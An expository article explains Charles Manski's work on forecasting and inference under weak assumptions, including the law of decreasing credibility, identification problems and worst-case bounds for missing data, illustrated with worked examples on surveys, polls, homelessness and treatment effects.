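# Forecasting without a known data-generating process: Manski's trade-off between strong assumptions and credible conclusions

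## What does it mean to forecast without assuming a data-generating process?

Forecasting means using what one has observed to predict what one has not, such as next year's inflation or the number of flu patients a hospital will admit in January. Economists and statisticians call the mechanism that produces those outcomes the data-generating process. For inflation, it includes the pricing decisions of millions of firms, wage bargains, harvests and central bank decisions, and nobody has a full description of it. In practice, a forecaster uses a much simpler description and calculates as if it were true.

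Since the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski has studied what researchers can conclude when they know little about the process behind their data. He argues that stronger assumptions yield sharper conclusions but make them less credible, and he calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude."

### Models, assumptions and kinds of forecast

A model describes the process in outline and leaves some numbers to estimate from data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans defined a model more strictly, as a set of structures, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). A structure describes the process completely, with equations that have a value for every coefficient and exact probabilities for the unobserved influences. For example, "the series follows a straight line plus random noise" is a model, and "the line starts at 17 and rises by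 1.2 a period, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.3" is one structure inside it.

An assumption is any condition that the forecaster imposes on the process, and it is stronger the more processes it rules out. "The level never changes" is stronger than "the level changes by the same amount every period", because the second allows any constant change, including zero. Adopting a model means assuming that the true process is one of the model's structures, which is usually false. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, describe forecasting models as condensed versions of a far more complex and possibly changing process, and recommend treating them all as misspecified. A misspecified model can still forecast well, but the fact that a model implies a forecast is not by itself a reason to believe it.

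A point forecast gives a single number, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes as the expected or most likely outcome. An interval forecast gives a range, often with a probability attached. If a method produces a hundred 95% intervals, about 95 of them should contain the outcome (*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, 2020). A probability forecast gives the likelihood of every possible outcome. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) describes its aim as approximating the entire distribution of outcomes that the unknown process produces, which makes it the most ambitious of the three. Forecasting more than a single number is useful in practice because a health authority planning hospital capacity has to know how far case numbers could depart from the best guess (Besher, Pathak and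 colleagues, *Beyond Point Forecasts*, 2026).

Most of Manski's ranges consist of all the values that are possible given the data and the assumptions, without assigning probabilities to those values. If the range is 45 to 60 percent, a value of 62 would contradict something the forecaster has observed or assumed, but the range does not imply that 52 is more likely than 46.

### Three curves through six points

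Suppose a quantity took the values 15, 24, 16, 21, 18 and 26 in six successive periods, and a forecaster wants to predict its value in periods 7 and 16. Three simple curves are candidates. Least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, gives the following.

| Curve | Assumption about the level | Typical miss on the six points | Forecast one period ahead | Forecast ten periods ahead |
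|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | It never changes | 4.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Straight line | It rises by the same amount each period (here 1.2) | 4.3 | 24.2 | 35.0 |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each period (here 6.4%) | 4.2 | 24.7 | 43.1 |

The typical miss here is the residual standard error, which adjusts for the constant having one fitted parameter and the line and exponential having two each. Without that adjustment, the root-mean-square misses are 4.0 for the constant and 3.5 for each of the other two. The constant could not have fit better than the others on this measure, because it is a special case of both. With only six points this noisy, the differences provide very little basis for choosing a curve. One period ahead, the three forecasts lie within five units of one another, which is about the size of the noise. Ten periods ahead, the exponential forecast is more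 than twice the constant one.

Reporting an interval does not solve this problem. If the misses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard formula gives the constant a 95% prediction interval for period 16 of about 8 to 32. For the straight line, it gives about −3 to 73. Each interval accounts for noise and the small sample, but assumes that its own curve has the right shape. The constant's interval excludes the point forecasts of the other two curves.

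All three rows of the table use the same six numbers, so whatever separates the forecasts must come from the assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes the general rule as a schema:

assumptions + data → conclusions

Econometricians, he adds, find this so self-evident that they rarely discuss it.

It applies just as much to large datasets. In a common policy research problem, two groups live under policy A, then one switches to policy B while the other stays with A. A researcher wants to know what would have happened to the switchers under A, which nobody can observe. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out three assumptions that each yield an exact answer. In an invented example, the outcome is a crime rate that starts at 10 for the switchers and 6 for the others. After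 the switch, the rates are 9 for the switchers and 7 for the others.

- If nothing but the policy changed for the switchers, their rate under A would have stayed at 10, and policy B cut crime by 1.
- If the two groups respond to A in the same way, the switchers would have been at 7, and policy B raised crime by 2.
- If the switchers would have changed by as much as the others did, they would have been at 11, and policy B cut crime by 2.

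So even the direction of the effect depends on which assumption is made. Having millions of people in each group would make the averages more precise but would not resolve the disagreement. Manski and Pepper used this set-up to study the death penalty and murder rates, and later laws on carrying handguns. Dominitz and Manski note that in practice the three assumptions generally conflict, and that possibly none of them holds.

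A forecaster who lets a flexible algorithm find the pattern, instead of choosing a curve or theory, still relies on assumptions about the data. The statistician Leo Breiman came close to recommending this approach in 2001. He proposed judging a prediction method by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning observations not used in the fitting, and wrote that the theory needs only the assumption that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, suspect that Breiman also had in mind the condition that the data come from the same distribution as the cases one wants to predict. They also cite the statistician David Cox's reply that the black-box approach might be preferable when the new cases closely resemble the old. Under quite different conditions, Cox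 wrote, prediction without some understanding of the underlying process becomes "more and more tentative".

Forecasting "without a data-generating process" therefore still requires assumptions, perhaps only that the future cases resemble the past ones. The forecaster just doesn't commit to one particular process or one family of curves. It is useful to ask which assumptions a forecast rests on and how strong they are.

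### Imprecision and identification

More data would solve only some of these problems. It reduces statistical imprecision, which is the uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 20 in the population, the average of a random sample of 100 people will typically miss the population average by about 2, and the average of 10,000 people by about 0.2.

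Forecasts have the same kind of error. Elliott and Timmermann consider a linear model that is correct but has *k* unknown coefficients, which the forecaster estimates from *T* past periods. The expected squared error of the next forecast is roughly σ²(1 + *k*/*T*), where σ² is the variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew every coefficient. With ten coefficients, estimation adds about 20 percent to this error when there are 50 past periods and about 0.2 percent when there are 5,000.

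An identification problem is uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. To isolate it, Koopmans imagined a researcher who already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if the sample were infinite, and asked what this researcher still could not determine. His leading example is a market. The version here follows his argument with invented numbers, writing *q* for quantity and *p* for price:

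demand: *q* = 10 − *p* + *u*

supply: *q* = 4 + *p* + *v*

The terms *u* and *v* are random shifts that average zero and that nobody observes. Each period the market settles where both equations hold, so the researcher sees a cloud of points around a price of 3 and a quantity of 7. Now add two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation:

*q* = 8 − *p*/3 + (2*u* + *v*)/3

Every observation also satisfies this equation. It slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and its shift term averages zero. No number of observations can show that it is not the demand curve. But suppose the government fixes the price at 6 and wants to forecast how much people will try to buy. The true curve gives 4 on average and the false one gives 6.

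Someone who only wants to forecast next period's price in the free market does not face this identification problem. They can use the average past price without knowing the supply or demand curve, provided the curves keep shifting as they did before. Whether an identification problem arises therefore depends on the question as well as the data.

Koopmans also showed how the demand curve can be identified. Suppose that the good is a crop and that rainfall affects how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on how much buyers want. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations would include rainfall, so only the true demand equation satisfies the assumption about buyers. This approach requires both that new assumption and a new kind of data, rainfall records. More data on prices and quantities alone would not have identified the demand curve.

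Surveys have their own identification problem because some people do not answer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that the response rate of the main US household employment survey fell to 67.1 percent in July 2025, from close to 90 percent a decade earlier. At that rate, contacting ten times as many households would bring in ten times as many answers, but about a third of the households would still not respond. To learn about non-respondents, a researcher needs either another source, such as administrative records, or an assumption about how they compare with respondents.

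The three curves involve both problems. If one could observe many more series from the same process over the same six periods, the averages would eventually show whether the level was flat or rising, but not what happens afterwards. A process that follows the straight line up to period 6 and then stops rising would fit every past observation as well as the line, but it gives a value of 23 in period 16, while the line gives 35. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 when he argued that past observation alone cannot settle whether green things will stay green or turn blue. Manski comments that a scientist can reasonably find it credible that they will stay green, but only by assuming that the physical properties of objects are stable over time.

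In *Acceptance speech*, given when he received the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award, Manski (2026) said that empirical researchers normally assume good data and a well-understood environment, then report only the statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples. The constant's interval of 8 to 32 is a small example. It measures the noise around a flat level but does not account for the possibility that the level is not flat.

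### Two ways of assuming less

Econometricians have developed one response, partial identification. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a procedure in which the researcher starts from the data and assumes only enough about the sampling to ensure that the distribution of the observed variables becomes known as data accumulate. The result is the set of values that remain possible for the quantity of interest. The researcher then adds assumptions and reports how each changes the set. The set may shrink to a single value, but this is not the aim. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) applies the idea to prediction and arrives at a set of forecast distributions, where a conventional model would supply one.

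The other response, distribution-free prediction, comes from statistics and machine learning. It puts a range around the output of any forecasting method and guarantees, without a model of the process, how often such ranges will contain the outcome. Its best-known form, conformal prediction, assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) combines the two approaches to handle outcomes known only to lie within an interval, such as an income between two figures.

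Both approaches assume less than a fitted curve does, but they relax different assumptions. Applied to the series 15, 24, 16, 21, 18, 26, exchangeability would mean that the six numbers were equally likely to have arrived in any other order. This allows noise of any shape but rules out a trend, as the constant does. A forecaster working with partial identification might take the current level to be 20 and assume only that it rises or falls by at most 2 units a period. The level in period 16 could then be anything from 0 to 40, a range that includes the straight line's forecast of 35 but not the exponential's 43.

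## What does Manski's law of decreasing credibility say, and is it true?

Manski (2003) states the law of decreasing credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." For example, a forecaster who assumes that a level moves by at most 2 units a period can give only a wide range for period 16, while one who assumes a straight line can give an exact figure. Most people would find the range more believable.

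Manski draws a dilemma from the law. With a given set of data, a researcher who wants a sharper answer has to assume more, which makes the answer less credible. At one extreme, the researcher uses the evidence alone and reaches a conclusion that is as credible as it can be but often very weak. At the other, the researcher makes an assumption strong enough to pick out a single value, and the conclusion loses credibility. Manski sees a "vast middle ground" in between. Three years later, in the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) gave the law's name to the dilemma itself.

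The idea of such a trade-off is older than Manski's law. Tamer's (2010) review of the field, *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, compares it to a principle that Clyde Coombs described in 1965 as buying information with assumptions.

### Why researchers assume too much

Manski worried about this trade-off long before he named it. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, a paper for the American Sociological Association, Manski (1992) asked why research so rarely settles questions such as how welfare affects work. His main answer was that the data are limited and many assumptions are plausible, so researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions without anyone making a logical mistake.

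He also wrote that scientists reward colleagues who produce strong new findings, and that the public rewards people who offer simple analyses and clear recommendations. These rewards tempt researchers to maintain assumptions far stronger than they can defend. When researchers give in, the field becomes what he called "forensic" social science, in which people argue over how to interpret shared data and no evidence can settle the argument.

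Manski published nearly the same remarks in a 1995 book and has quoted them ever since. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) explains that they summed up many conversations. When he first presented his bounds publicly in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman replied that a client needs a single number. These remarks help to explain why researchers choose strong assumptions, but they are not evidence for the law. Judging whether the law is true requires knowing what credibility is and whether it falls as assumptions get stronger.

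### What credibility means

In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*, Manski (2013) notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credibility" as the quality of being credible, "credible" as believable, and "believable" as credible. Because these definitions are circular, he concludes that he has to use the concept without a deep definition. He also regards credibility as subjective, since each person judges it on their own terms.

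More recently, Manski suggested that a prediction is credible if it rests on well-supported assumptions and sufficient data, but immediately called this superficial, because "well-supported" and "sufficient" need defining too. He views credibility "in an ordinal way", meaning that one can rank assumptions as more or less credible without measuring how much they differ. He also says that the law does not specify how scientists should do the ranking.

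Molinari links an assumption's credibility to its source. In her view, an assumption can be highly credible if it comes from economic theory or from knowledge of how the data arose, as when a researcher assigned people to groups at random. It is less credible if the researcher adopted it to make the problem manageable or the answer precise, as with a convenient shape for a curve. In a 1950 passage that Tamer quotes, Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned that "scientific honesty" requires a model to rest on prior knowledge of the subject and not on the wish to identify a particular quantity.

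Knowing where an assumption comes from helps in judging its credibility, but people will still disagree. Molinari's example of a credible assumption from economic theory is that people optimize. In his 2006 lecture, Manski criticized a closely related assumption, rational expectations. He thought it had little empirical support because it implies that ordinary people solve inference problems that social scientists have been unable to solve.

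Some of these disagreements can go on indefinitely because the assumptions are non-refutable, meaning that the available data are consistent with both them and their rivals. A survey, for example, contains no answers from the people who did not respond, so its data can never contradict the assumption that they resemble those who did. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, points out that a researcher can hold such an assumption forever without making a logical error, and can even shift the burden of proof by promising to keep it until someone disproves it.

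Manski finds both sides of the American death penalty debate treating a lack of credible evidence against their belief as a reason to act on it. This doesn't make either belief more credible. Someone who doubts that executions deter murder may argue that, without credible evidence of deterrence, society should act as if there is none, while someone who believes in deterrence may argue that, without credible evidence against it, society should act as if executions do deter.

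### The law as a theorem

Manski presents the law as a caution and does not prove it. But if credibility means probability, there is a short proof for the case where one assumption implies the other.

Suppose a city asks all its households whether they would use a planned bus line. Half of them answer, and 60 percent of those say yes. The share of all households that would say yes is 30 percent plus half of the unknown share among those that didn't answer. An analyst considers several assumptions about how far that unknown share is from 60 percent, and decides how probable each one is.

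| Assumption about the silent households | Analyst's probability | Range for all households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% to 80% |
| The groups differ by at most 10 points | 90% | 55% to 65% |
| The groups differ by at most 3 points | 50% | 58.5% to 61.5% |
| The groups are exactly equal | Almost 0% | 60% |

Each assumption implies the ones above it, and each range lies inside the ones above it. The ranges nest this way whenever one assumption implies another. The region under an assumption consists of the values that some process could produce while agreeing with both the data and the assumption. If assumption A implies assumption B, any process that satisfies A also satisfies B, so every value in the region under A is also in the region under B.

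The probabilities are ordered as well. B can be true in two ways, with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) ≥ P(A).

In the example, the analyst's 90 percent is the sum of the 50 percent she gives to a difference of at most 3 points and the 40 percent she must give to a difference between 3 and 10. She gives exact equality almost no probability because the difference could take a great many values and she has no reason to single out zero.

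Manski's wording needs a small correction, because the proof shows only that credibility never rises as assumptions get stronger. It can stay the same. An analyst who was certain that the difference could not be between 3 and 10 points would find the two middle assumptions equally probable, and could report the narrower range without losing credibility. Credibility falls only if the stronger assumption excludes cases that she considers possible.

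The law also describes how people should judge credibility, and they often judge differently. In the "conjunction fallacy", people think a detailed claim is more probable than a vaguer claim that it implies. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a related habit, the "confidence heuristic", by which people take confidence as a sign of expertise. This backfires when they get feedback on the speaker's accuracy. Speakers can also lose credibility by giving an exact prediction of something that nobody can calculate. So strong assumptions may make a forecaster more persuasive, at least for a while, without making the forecast more likely to be right.

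### The Bayesian "credible set" is something else

Bayesian statisticians express uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible truths, and call a set of values with high probability, often 95 percent, a credible set. Despite the name, such a set may not be credible in Manski's sense.

Suppose the bus survey had instead been a random sample from a very large city, with 10,000 households answering and the same response rate and share saying yes. A Bayesian who assumed that silent households were just like those that answered, and who had no strong prior about the share, would get a 95 percent credible set of about 59 to 61 percent. The analyst in the table would give that range a probability of at most 50 percent. The true share lies in it only if the two groups differ by at most about 2 points, and she gives no more than 50 percent to a difference of 3 points or less. The Bayesian's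 95 percent is valid only if the assumption is true.

A more careful Bayesian could put a probability distribution on the difference between the groups. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed something like this in 1977. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers usually have little credible basis for choosing the distribution. The survey would not help them correct a poor choice, because it provides no information about the difference.

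Their second objection is that probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so when a Bayesian recognizes a new possibility, the old ones together have to become less probable. Suppose the analyst at first considers only differences of up to 10 points and gives 56 percent to "at most 3". If she then realizes the difference could be larger, sets aside 10 percent for that, and scales everything else down in proportion, "at most 3" falls to about 50 percent, although she has learned nothing about small differences. Dominitz and Manski therefore find the Bayesian notion unattractive for comparing different lists of possibilities. But "at most 10" is at least as probable as "at most 3" both before and after the change, and the proof relies only on that ranking.

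### Assumptions that the law does not rank

Researchers often have to choose between assumptions none of which implies another. The three assumptions in the earlier crime example are like this, so the proof does not apply to them, and comparing them requires some knowledge of the places and the period.

The law is false if we measure the strength of an assumption by how much it narrows the range. Assuming that at most 30 percent of the silent households would use the bus gives a range of 30 to 45 percent, which is 15 points wide. Assuming that the groups differ by at most 10 points gives a range only 10 points wide. The first assumption is therefore weaker by this measure, but the analyst considers it far less credible because it requires the groups to differ by at least 30 points.

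A researcher can partly avoid this by assuming only that at least one of the three crime assumptions is true. This is weaker than each of them, so it is at least as credible as the most credible one. It implies that policy B cut crime by 1, cut it by 2, or raised it by 2. Tamer describes a similar procedure, in which a researcher starts with a complete model, replaces the doubtful assumptions one by one, and collects the answers. The true answer can still be missing if all the models are wrong. Manski also told an audience in Stockholm to remain skeptical even when researchers reach the same result from different assumptions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Charles Manski*, a report on his lectures there.

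The law also applies only to a fixed set of data, as Manski (2025) makes explicit in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. Better data can ease the dilemma. If the city interviewed a random tenth of the silent households and all of them answered, it could estimate the missing share and narrow the range without assuming anything about how silent households compare with the rest. Random assignment can also ease the dilemma in experiments. Manski thinks that an ideal randomized experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out, may be the only setting where scientists agree that missing outcomes are distributed like observed ones. That assumption is highly credible there but barely believable in the bus survey, although it is equally strong in both.

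### True conclusions from false assumptions

The law is about the credibility of an inference, which is easy to confuse with the probability that its conclusion is true. Suppose the city council only wants to know whether a majority of households would use the bus. A consultant assumes that silent households are exactly like the others, calculates 60 percent, and answers yes. The analyst thinks the assumption is almost certainly false but agrees with the answer. There is a majority if more than 40 percent of the silent households would use the bus, so the two groups could differ by almost 20 points without changing the conclusion. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they differ by at most 10 points, so she must think a majority is at least 90 percent likely.

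A conclusion is at least as probable as the assumptions that imply it. It is true whenever they are, and it may be true when they are not, which is one reason false models sometimes predict well. Rejecting an assumption is therefore not enough reason to reject a conclusion drawn from it. The consultant gave a poor reason for a claim that is probably true. Assuming a difference of at most 10 points, instead of exact equality, gives the council a much better reason for the same claim. Researchers can improve many arguments this way, by looking for the weakest assumption that still gives the answer.

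For the ranges themselves, the law does carry over from assumptions to conclusions. If the true share is between 58.5 and 61.5, it is also between 55 and 65. The conclusion that the share is a majority is different because it follows from either range.

### How much to assume

If credibility were all that mattered, nobody would assume anything. The analyst would report 30 to 80 percent and be certain of it, but that range would be of little help to the council. The law implies that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, but it doesn't determine how strong the assumptions should be. In 2006, Manski declined to recommend any particular assumption because credibility depends on context, and described his goal as providing "a menu of possibilities". Dominitz and Manski suggest working up from minimal assumptions, or down from strong ones, until the balance seems acceptable to the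 researcher. Other scientists would choose the simplest assumption that fits the data, but Dominitz and Manski reject that rule.

Dominitz and Manski name the errors at both extremes in terms of the state space, the list of possible truths that a decision maker takes into account. Incredible certitude means using a list that is too short, in the extreme case a single possibility chosen without good grounds. Nihilism means using a list that is too long because the decision maker ignores credible information.

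Either error can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the bus line is worth building if at least 50 percent of households would use it, and larger buses are worth buying above 62 percent. A planner who is certain the share is 60 percent will reject the larger buses, although the analyst's 90 percent assumption allows a share of 63 percent. A nihilist who considers everything from 30 to 80 percent cannot rule out abandoning the line. If the groups differ by at most 10 points, building the line is the better choice at every share that remains possible.

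But the analyst also gives 10 percent to a larger difference. Whether it is nihilism to keep those cases on the list depends on how costly an unused bus line would be and how much she really knows about the households that did not answer. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that some people call an analysis without assumptions about missing data nihilistic, but reply that it is not when researchers understand little about why the data are missing. They also concede that telling people to choose a "credible" or "realistic" state space is meaningless in itself, because those words are vague too. "Nihilism" is therefore a useful name for an error, but without a definition of credibility, we can't use it to tell who is making that error.

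### Do weak assumptions produce agreement?

Manski has another argument for starting with weak assumptions, which does not depend on measuring credibility. Researchers who hold different strong assumptions often share a weaker one. If they first establish what follows from the weaker assumption, they create what he calls a "domain of consensus". In his 2006 lecture, Manski explained that this confines their disagreement to the questions that require controversial assumptions.

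The logic is sound. Suppose one researcher believes that silent households are like the others, and another believes that 52 percent of them would use the bus. The first predicts that 60 percent of all households would use it, and the second predicts 56 percent. Both beliefs imply that the two groups of households differ by at most 10 points, so both researchers must accept a range of 55 to 65 percent and the conclusion that a majority would use the bus. If the council only needs to know whether a majority would use it, it can act without deciding which researcher is right.

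A third researcher believes that people ignored the survey because they never take buses, and that only 20 percent of them would use the line, which gives a forecast of 40 percent. All three researchers can still agree that respondents and nonrespondents differ by at most 40 points, but the forecast then ranges from 40 to 80 percent, which leaves open whether a majority would use the line. Weakening an assumption always allows more people to accept it, but it may no longer settle the question they wanted to agree on.

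Policy researchers often cannot rank treatments without an assumption that some of them may reject. Manski showed that without assumptions about how people came to receive their treatments, data on those treatments and people's outcomes can never establish that one treatment is better than another. Such data are always consistent with the two treatments having the same distribution of outcomes. Researchers can still agree on a range for each treatment.

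Agreement also does not make an assumption true. Manski calls it "overreach" to describe a scientific consensus as a fact, and warns that premature consensus can discourage researchers from exploring useful ideas. A World Economic Forum (2014) column gives the example of support in economics for floating exchange rates, which relied on assumptions about the financial system that later proved problematic. The column blames economists for confusing "a model for the model". A consensus that is broad because its assumption is weak has some protection against this error, since the assumption excludes fewer possibilities, but a consensus on a strong assumption lacks that protection even if it includes the whole profession.

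Experiments on public trust give the argument limited support. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that people tended to trust a source less when experts disagreed (for example, when half believed that studies link aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it) than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. This suggests that scientists who can agree on a range may keep more trust than scientists who defend competing exact answers. But the review also covers a study of news stories in which readers trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the uncertainty than when the scientists who did the work raised it.

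## What can be predicted with no assumption about the unobserved cases?

In the bus survey, the analyst who assumed nothing about the households that did not respond could conclude only that between 30 and 80 percent of all households would use the line. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed how to calculate such ranges. A study of homelessness had prompted his work. Irving Piliavin and a colleague interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 to learn how likely such people were to have a home six months later, but by then they could find only some of those they had interviewed.

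### Deriving the bound

The researchers had interviewed 106 men. They found 64 of them again, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 men who had a home combines the men they found with the men they did not:

share with a home = (64/106) × (21/64) + (42/106) × *u*

Here *u* is the share with a home among the 42 missing men. The interviews supply every other number. *u* is a share, so it must be between 0 and 1. The share with a home among all 106 men is therefore between 21/106, or 20 percent, if none of the missing men had a home, and 63/106, or 59 percent, if all of them did.

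The same steps work for any outcome with known limits. Let *p* be the share of the population that researchers can observe, *m* the average outcome in that group, and *u* the average among everyone else. Let *L* and *H* be the lowest and highest values that the outcome can take. The population average is *pm* + (1 − *p*)*u*, and *u* can be anything from *L* to *H*, so

*pm* + (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ population average ≤ *pm* + (1 − *p*)*H*

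The range is (1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*) wide. For a yes-or-no outcome, *L* is 0 and *H* is 1, so the width is the share of unobserved cases. For the homeless men, that is 42 out of 106, or about 40 percent. The width does not depend on *m*. If all 64 observed men had been living in homes, the range would have been 60 to 100 percent, which is just as wide.

No calculation could narrow the range without adding an assumption. Any number of the missing men, from none to all, might have been homeless, so every value in the range is consistent with the interviews. Molinari proves this formally and calls the two ends "worst case bounds".

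The researchers also interviewed 31 women and found 14 of them again, of whom 3 had a home. The women's range is therefore 10 to 65 percent. The ranges do not establish whether men or women escaped homelessness more often, because the men's rate could be anywhere from 45 points below the women's to 50 points above it. If the missing people were like those the researchers found, 33 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women had a home, which would suggest that men escaped homelessness more often.

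Even these ranges depend on the people interviewed being a random sample of the homeless population and on the researchers having correctly recorded who had a home. The samples were also small, so the ends of the ranges are only estimates, and Manski advised caution in reading them.

### Outcomes without a limit

The formula needs the limits *L* and *H*. Suppose a survey asks 100 households about their income, and 90 of them answer, with an average of $50,000. If income cannot be negative, the average for all 100 households is at least $45,000. But there is no highest possible income, so the range has no upper end. One household that did not answer could add $10 million to the average if it had an income of $1 billion, and its income could be even higher. For an outcome with no limit in either direction, such as a company's profit or loss, the range for the average runs from minus infinity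 to plus infinity, even if only one case is missing.

Researchers can still bound the share of such outcomes that fall below a given value, because falling below it is a yes-or-no outcome. If 72 of the 90 observed households earn less than $80,000, then between 72 and 82 percent of all 100 households do.

They can also find a range for the median, taken here as the 50th lowest of the 100 incomes. If the ten silent households are all poorer than the rest, the median is the 40th lowest recorded income. If they are all richer, it is the 50th lowest. The median must lie between those two incomes. This works whenever more than half of the households answer. In his 1992 paper for sociologists, Manski suggested that social scientists had long known they could learn nothing about the average of an unlimited outcome, and had wrongly concluded that they could learn nothing at all.

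### A poll with a 1.4 percent response rate

The range becomes very wide when data are missing for almost everyone. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) calculates it for a national New York Times/Siena College poll on the race between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, conducted from June 28 to July 2, 2024. (Their later paper on artificial superintelligence gives the date as May.) The pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters, and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Of these, 49 percent preferred Trump, 41 percent preferred Biden, and 10 percent chose neither. Pollsters conventionally leave out the last group, which gives Trump 49/90, or 54.4 percent.

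With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the ends of the range are:

lower end: 0.0136 × 0.544 ≈ 0.007

upper end: 0.0136 × 0.544 + 0.9864 ≈ 0.994

So Trump's support among registered voters was somewhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent.

A pollster who reports 54.4 percent instead has to assume that the responses are missing at random, which here means that people who did not respond had the same preferences as people who did. Dominitz and Manski do not find this credible. For example, supporters of a candidate who is behind may be less willing to talk to pollsters.

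The conventional margin of error does not reflect this doubt. For 1,532 respondents, the standard formula gives 2.5 points, and the pollsters reported 2.8 after adjusting for the survey's design. That margin measures how far a random sample of the people willing to respond might differ from all such people, but not how those people might differ from everyone else. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Clinton says the margin is "not a statement of how accurate the poll is".

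More respondents at the same response rate would shrink the margin of error but leave the range at 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Weighting would not narrow the range either. A pollster with too few young respondents can count each of them more heavily, but this corrects the result only if young people who respond have the same preferences as those who do not. If the pollster assumes nothing about the non-respondents in any age group, all or none of them might prefer Trump.

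### Outcomes that people never experienced

Outcomes can also be missing when everyone answers. When a patient has surgery, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient on medication. Manski applied the bound to this problem in 1990. The outcome under surgery is missing for everyone who did not have it, so the width of the range is their share of all patients. The table shows an invented hospital with 100 patients.

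| | Surgery | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 40 | 60 |
| Patients who received it and recovered | 30 | 36 |
| Recovery rate among those patients | 75% | 60% |
| Possible recovery rate if all 100 received it | 30% to 90% | 36% to 76% |

Anyone who concludes that surgery is better because 75 percent recovered rather than 60 percent assumes that the two groups of patients were alike. Choosing patients for surgery at random would justify that assumption, but the doctors may have operated on healthier patients. Without the assumption, giving everyone surgery instead of medication might raise the recovery rate by as much as 54 points (90 − 36) or lower it by as much as 46 (30 − 76).

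This range for the effect is 100 points wide. Before the study, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100 points, so the data have halved the range. The width is always 100 points when everyone receives one of two treatments, because the study records only one of each patient's two possible outcomes.

The no-assumption interval for the average treatment effect also always includes zero, as Molinari points out, so data alone cannot rank two treatments. The hospital's records contain only one result for each patient, so they cannot rule out that every patient would have had the same result under either treatment.

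A government that wants to forecast the effect of extending a program to the whole country faces the same problem, because it has not observed outcomes under the program for people who have not yet taken part. If nobody has taken part, the rate of a yes-or-no outcome under the program could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

### The future as missing data

A forecast of the future usually has no observed cases, but sometimes part of the forecast period has already passed. Suppose a weather station has recorded rain on 120 of the first 273 days of the year, and a forecaster wants to know the share of rainy days for the whole year. The remaining 92 days are missing data. If it rains on none of them, the share will be 33 percent, and if it rains on all of them, it will be 58 percent. The range is 25 points wide because a quarter of the year is still unobserved.

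A forecaster predicting next year's share of rainy days has observed none of those days, so *p* in the formula is zero and the range is 0 to 100 percent. A century of rainfall records would not narrow the range, because those records cover other years. For a quantity with no limits, such as next year's inflation, the range is unlimited.

In his 1992 paper, Manski called this kind of problem extrapolation, meaning prediction at a value of some variable where there are no observations. In forecasting, that variable is the date. He distinguished extrapolation from nonresponse, because a survey with missing answers still has some answers from the population being studied. Dominitz and Manski still count extrapolation as a missing-data problem. They describe the solution in similar terms, saying that researchers need credible assumptions that connect the population they have observed to the one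 they want to predict.

Past data alone cannot establish this connection, because models that fit the past equally well can disagree about later dates, as the three curves did. Manski adds that a model's failure at those later dates is "inherently not detectable" with the same data. A forecaster can detect it once those dates arrive, but people usually have to decide before then.

The assumption that links past and future also has to be specific enough. Manski showed that assuming only that a level changes smoothly, without sudden jumps, is not enough to predict anything where there are no observations. Smoothness implies that the level will stay near today's for dates close enough to today, but not how close the date has to be or how much the level can change. The earlier assumption that a level moves by at most 2 units a period does produce a range, because it sets a maximum for the change.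 A forecaster can assume much less than a straight line, but without any link between past and future, the forecast has to include every value that was possible before anyone collected data.

### Are the ranges too wide to use?

The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey came close to Manski's method 35 years before he published it. In 1954, in a book on the statistics of Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behavior, they suggested calculating how large a survey's error could be if nobody knew anything about the people who did not respond. Cochran played the idea down in 1977 because, according to Manski, he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

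This objection is serious even for surveys with much better response rates than the 2024 poll. If a survey had the same 67 percent response rate as the main US employment survey, and 4 percent of its respondents were unemployed, the unemployed share of the whole population could be anywhere from about 3 to 36 percent. Economists would not find the upper part of that range plausible.

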